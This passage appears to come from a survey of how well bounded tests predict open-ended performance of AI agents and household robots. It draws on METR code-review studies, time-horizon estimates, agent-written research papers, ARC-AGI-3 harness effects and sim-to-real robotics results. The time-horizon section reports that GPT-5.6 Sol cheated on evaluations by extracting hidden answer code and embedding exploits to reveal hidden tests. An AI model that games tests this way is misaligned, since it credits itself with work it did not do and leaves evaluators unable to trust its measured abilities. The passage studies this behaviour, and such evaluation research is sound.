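PCML's pessimistic model makes that mistake easier to avoid, because it has no rule for a state that nobody has tested. A program could check which parts of her request the model covers. It might report that the robot usually makes the bed when its battery is charged, that nobody has tested whether it can do so with other people in the room, and that the vocabulary has no word for her mother's dried flowers. She could then put the flowers away herself.

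## Whether bounded tests predict performance on open-ended tasks

In a bounded test, the assessor fixes the task and the measure of success before the agent starts. In an open-ended task neither is fixed, and the owner of a household robot may know whether she is satisfied only when she sees the flat. She might use bounded tests to predict three different things:

- Rankings: if robot A did better than robot B in the tests, it will also do better in her flat.
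- Success rates: if robot A carried plates safely in 90 per cent of the tests, it will do so in about 90 per cent of attempts at home.
- Conditions of failure: if robot A dropped plates in the tests when the sun was low, it will also drop them at home when the sun is low.

Studies of software, research and robotics support these predictions to different degrees. Rankings carry over from bounded tests to open-ended tasks most often, with important exceptions, but success rates frequently do not.

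### Code that passes its tests

Software projects already have both automatic tests and human judges, so researchers can compare the two. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does this for 18 real requests for changes to two large open-source programs. Each change had taken the programs' developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each change without seeing the developers' tests, and its code passed all the tests in 38 per cent of runs (±19 percentage points).

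METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and judged that none could be merged (added to the program) without changes. Of the four that had passed every test, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one did not correctly do what was requested. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the time a developer had taken to do the whole job.

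Four submissions are too few to give a reliable rate. If half of all test-passing submissions were fit to merge, a reviewer would still reject all four about 6 per cent of the time.

METR (2026) ran a larger comparison with maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a program. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 submissions by agents running on five models. The submissions answered requests from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of real software problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each submission.

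The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past, and accepted only 68 per cent. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34 per cent became 50 per cent. On average, acceptance rates were 34.9 percentage points below test scores before the adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the submissions that passed the tests.

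METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable work. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after comments. The newest models in the study also date from 2025. But anyone who read a test score as the share of problems an agent could solve unaided would have greatly overestimated that share.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write them to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. In METR's sample, maintainers looked at failed submissions for 27 requests and found only one request where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

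Claude 4 Opus passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work, because much of the additional code that passed was of poor quality. METR also found that acceptance rates rose more slowly over time than test scores, but the evidence for this is weak. Test scores rose faster by 9.6 percentage points a year across all five models, and by 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had led the field at their release.

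The maintainers rejected some of the code because it broke other parts of the program or did not follow the project's standards. The test results were accurate, but the tests covered only part of what the maintainers wanted. A capability model has the same weakness when its vocabulary omits something the user cares about.

Even an acceptable change may not save time. In an earlier METR trial, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI in early 2025, although leading models could already complete 40 to 52 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. In a February progress report, METR (2026) says that newer models seem to speed developers up, but it no longer considers the trial reliable because some developers declined to take part or kept certain work out of the study.

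### The 50 per cent time horizon

METR also tries to measure how long a task an agent can manage. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes how METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR recorded how consistently the model completed each task, then calculated the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. The ability scales for language models also use the point where success falls to half, but they measure difficulty with written rubrics instead of hours.

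An agent's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take a person, not by how long the agent can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. Suppose an agent completes 90 per cent of tasks that take a person one hour, 60 per cent of four-hour tasks and 40 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Its 50 per cent time horizon is between four and eight hours, even if it spends only ten minutes on each task.

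In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) obtained three very different horizons, depending on how it scored cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

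METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent software.

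Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval runs from 13 hours to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, had already described values above 16 hours as unreliable with METR's current tasks, few of which are that long.

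A user cannot simply pick the figure that best matches her own work. Counting a stolen answer as a failure may understate the agent's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, but counting it as a success credits the agent with work it did not do. Open-ended tasks seldom have hidden tests to steal, but they may offer other shortcuts. METR also believes that prompts and task wording influence how often a model cheats, so the rate in these tests may not apply elsewhere.

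Even a robust estimate would be only an average. An agent with a ten-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, so a user would need other evidence to predict whether it will succeed at hers.

### Research projects without an automatic test

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents work that no program could mark. They asked an agent to write a new paper on the central research question of each of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the kind of data given to a model has changed. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the new papers as they would conference submissions.

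The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model and separate credit for GPUs. They searched the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers without engineering help. Some of this work impressed the reviewers, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Kirgis and colleagues trace the failures mainly to poor judgement. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out its early ideas with small experiments, then wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it had sought could work. When AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

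A capability model of these agents could have accurately assigned a high probability of success to "search the literature", "repair a computing environment" and "run an experiment" without predicting the rejections. The agents could carry out the steps, but they chose them badly and did not recognise what was wrong with the result. An assessor who predicts performance on a long task by combining results from shorter ones has to assume a sequence of steps, but in this study choosing the sequence was most of the task.

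Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and many of the same failures appeared. That agent also mismanaged its budget, but in the opposite way, by spending all of it in just over two days, so the general weakness was more consistent than the particular mistakes.

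The result also does not hold for every long project. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a similar agent built and published an iPhone app on its own. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model on the research questions.

### One model in two test set-ups

A model's score on the same tasks can change greatly with the harness, the software that shows the model the tasks, records what has happened and carries out the model's moves. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Its scores compare the number of actions a model takes with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

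With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. The table shows Astra's scores at five of the six settings for how much it reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
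| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. A tester who had results from only one harness might conclude that the amount of reasoning matters enormously (Standard) or hardly at all (Provider Adapter).

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

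Comparisons between models are misleading when the scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW's own journalists, compared Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. The lower figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent, so the comparison exaggerated Astra's lead but did not reverse the ranking.

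Each score therefore measures a model together with its harness. The Standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter is more useful to a customer whose product manages the model's memory the same way. The same applies to capability models, so if a manufacturer changes how a household robot stores its past reasoning, an assessor may need to test the robot again even though its language model is the same.

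ARC Prize cautions that the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Astra's near-perfect score is strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games of this kind, but the results from the two harnesses do not show how it would handle a task with no defined end.

### Simulated success and real success

Robotics researchers can check directly whether simulator results carry over to real robots by running the same control policy in both settings. They usually report how closely the two sets of results agree.

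Pearson correlation, written *r*, measures whether simulated and real success rates rise together in a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect match to a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. *SimFoundry* (2026) explains that it does not directly measure whether the simulator ranks policies correctly, and adds a second measure, Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV). *H2RBench* (2026) credits MMRV to SIMPLER, a 2024 set of simulated copies of real robot tests. For *N* policies with real success rates *r*₁ to *r*_N, it is:

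MMRV = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ |*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ| × **1**[the simulator orders *i* and *j* wrongly]

The last factor is 1 if the simulator puts the two policies in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies really succeed 80, 75 and 20 per cent of the time, and the simulator swaps the first two. Each of those two has a violation of 0.05 and the third has none, so MMRV is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. The score is low because the first two policies are almost equally good, so ranking them in the wrong order does little harm.

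Both measures can give a perfect score even when the simulated and real success rates differ. If the real rates are 80, 60 and 20 per cent and the simulated ones are 40, 30 and 10, *r* is exactly 1 and MMRV is 0, yet every simulated rate is half the real one. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that Pearson correlation can also be unstable when the policies have similar real success rates.

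Several recent simulators rank policies well but get their success rates wrong. *DREAM* (2026) rebuilt real scenes in a simulator and tested three types of policy on two tasks. Simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low in almost every case, but the comparison between policies held. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated scores were slightly too high but correlated strongly and positively with real ones on all four tasks. The test was fairly easy, because its starting positions resembled those in the simulator's training data. Simulators can err in either direction, so users have no standard correction to apply.

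Agreement between simulated and real results also depends on the type of task. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success rates on general handling tasks, but the correlation fell to 0.74 when the researchers included three tasks that need precision. In one task, placing glasses on a wooden shelf, the policy succeeded 70 per cent of the time in reality and never in the simulator, so an assessor relying on the simulator would have wrongly told the user that the robot could not do it.

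The robot may also succeed in different ways in the simulator and in reality. In another *X2Real* task, with a bowl and a spoon, it succeeded every time in reality and 80 per cent of the time in the simulator. The real robot placed the spoon smoothly on the first try, whereas the simulated robot could take several attempts to succeed. A user who cared about scratches on the bowl would learn little about them from the success rates.

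Such checks take effort because someone has to recreate the same scene in both settings. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) reports such a check for one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both settings and a third failed in both.

### Unsafe behaviour that recurs at a different rate

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured safety as well as success. A simulated robot performed household tasks while a program checked its behaviour against written safety rules. The robot broke a rule in 6 to 21 per cent of successful runs, depending on the policy. Some untrained policies looked safe largely because they often never touched anything.

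Peng and colleagues then ran three policies in four settings, both in the simulator and on a real robot arm, with 30 runs of each combination. The settings involved cluttered surfaces and opening a cabinet drawer. In all four, ranking the policies by how often they completed the task safely gave the same order in the simulator as on the real arm.

| Measure | Correlation between simulator and real robot |
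|---|---|
| Task success | 0.91 |
| Success without breaking a safety rule | 0.88 |
| Rate of safety violations | 0.09 |

The simulator was almost no help in predicting how often a policy would do something unsafe. When it ranked one policy as safer than another by this rate, tests on the real robot gave the same ranking in only two of six cases. But the simulator did reveal some of the unsafe behaviour. One policy sometimes knocked over an object before opening the drawer, both in the simulator and in reality.

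This suggests that users of a capability model should trust a listed side effect more than its stated probability. If a description includes a 2 per cent risk of a broken plate, the user has good reason to believe that a plate could break, but much less reason to rely on the 2 per cent figure.

The evidence for this distinction is limited. It comes from only 12 combinations, and a rate of 10 per cent measured over 30 runs has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. This sampling error alone weakens the correlation. The real scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately. A human operator judged the real runs while a program judged the simulated ones, so some of the disagreement may come from the scoring.

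### Robots on tasks that evaluators choose

The simulator comparisons used the same tasks in simulation and on real robots, so they tested the effect of moving to a real robot but not the effect of letting people choose what it does. *RoboArena* (2025) introduced a method for evaluating robots on tasks that people choose. Evaluators at seven academic institutions choose their own tasks and surroundings. Each evaluator runs two policies without knowing which is which and reports a preference, and the method combines these preferences into a ranking.

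In *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a ranking based on 612 such comparisons agreed more closely with an exhaustive reference ranking than rankings from conventional fixed tests at a single site did. Variety can therefore make a ranking more reliable, even though no two evaluators set quite the same test.

*RoboColosseum* extends the approach to 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories. It compares five vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, with three general AI models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The evaluator picks a feasible task using the objects at hand and writes the instruction.

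Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tasks into six types, such as stacking things or handling cloth, and no system succeeded more than 13 per cent of the time on any type. The systems included GPT-6 Astra, which has a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. Its puzzle score did not predict success with real objects, but the two tests demand different things, so this does not show that either is wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a bounded version. They trained the five vision-language-action models on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 fixed tasks and gave each model 25 trials per task. The best model for each robot had an average success rate of 82 per cent on a low-cost arm, 84 per cent on a research arm and 94 per cent on a two-armed robot. No model completed any of the tasks on a walking humanoid.

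The gap between these averages and the 13 per cent has more than one cause. In the bounded version, the models had been trained on the exact tasks, usually where the test was held. In the open version, they had no task-specific training. The 94 per cent success rate therefore applies only to jobs the robot has been trained to do.

Rankings also changed. MolmoAct2 scored highest of the five models on all six types of freely chosen task, but it did not come first on any of the three arm-based robots after training. Nguyen and colleagues report substantial reversals on all three. These reversals are weaker evidence against rankings than they appear, because the bounded version partly measures how well a model learns from demonstrations.

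Even within the bounded version, model rankings changed with the robot and the task. Agreement between the rankings on different types of robot was only 0.24 on Kendall's *W*, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. On the research arm, the model LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker in a holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but succeeded with the marker 22 times.

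### Predicting which tasks will fail

The evaluators also rated the difficulty of each freely chosen task from 1 to 10. Robots succeeded in 30.7 per cent of attempts at tasks rated 1 to 4 and in 0.4 per cent of those at tasks rated 9 or 10. Nguyen and colleagues combine the ratings with the results in a Rasch model, which uses the same logistic function of ability minus difficulty as Burden and colleagues' simplified measurement layout. The model takes the human rating as a first estimate of a task's difficulty and adjusts it using the results, for example raising it if both policies fail.

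The difficulty ratings suggest that people can roughly tell which requests a robot will fail at. But the evaluators appear to have recorded these ratings along with their scores for the two policies, so a task may have seemed harder because they had just watched both policies fail. The owner also can't learn from a single difficulty rating what she could change to make the task succeed.

Before their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues collected forecasts from 12 coauthors who work on AI research, evaluation or policy. The forecasters knew the agents' setup but not which research questions the agents would receive. The median forecast was a 30 per cent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Ten of the 12 correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. However, nine of the 11 who answered another question wrongly expected the agents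 to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

These specialists therefore underestimated the engineering, which is the part of the work that bounded tests cover best. The survey cannot show whether an assessment would have improved their forecasts, because none of the forecasters received one. Verma and colleagues did compare two groups in their study of capability descriptions, but the participants chose among fixed answers about a simple game.

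None of these studies tested a learned capability model on open-ended tasks, and neither did the experiments on iCaML, QACE, DAAISy or PCML. In a direct test, people would word their own requests and predict what an agent will do with each one, including its side effects. Half of them would read the agent's capability model before predicting. The researchers would then run the requests and compare the two groups' accuracy. Some requests would have to involve things missing from the model's vocabulary, to find out whether readers notice the omission or become overconfident.
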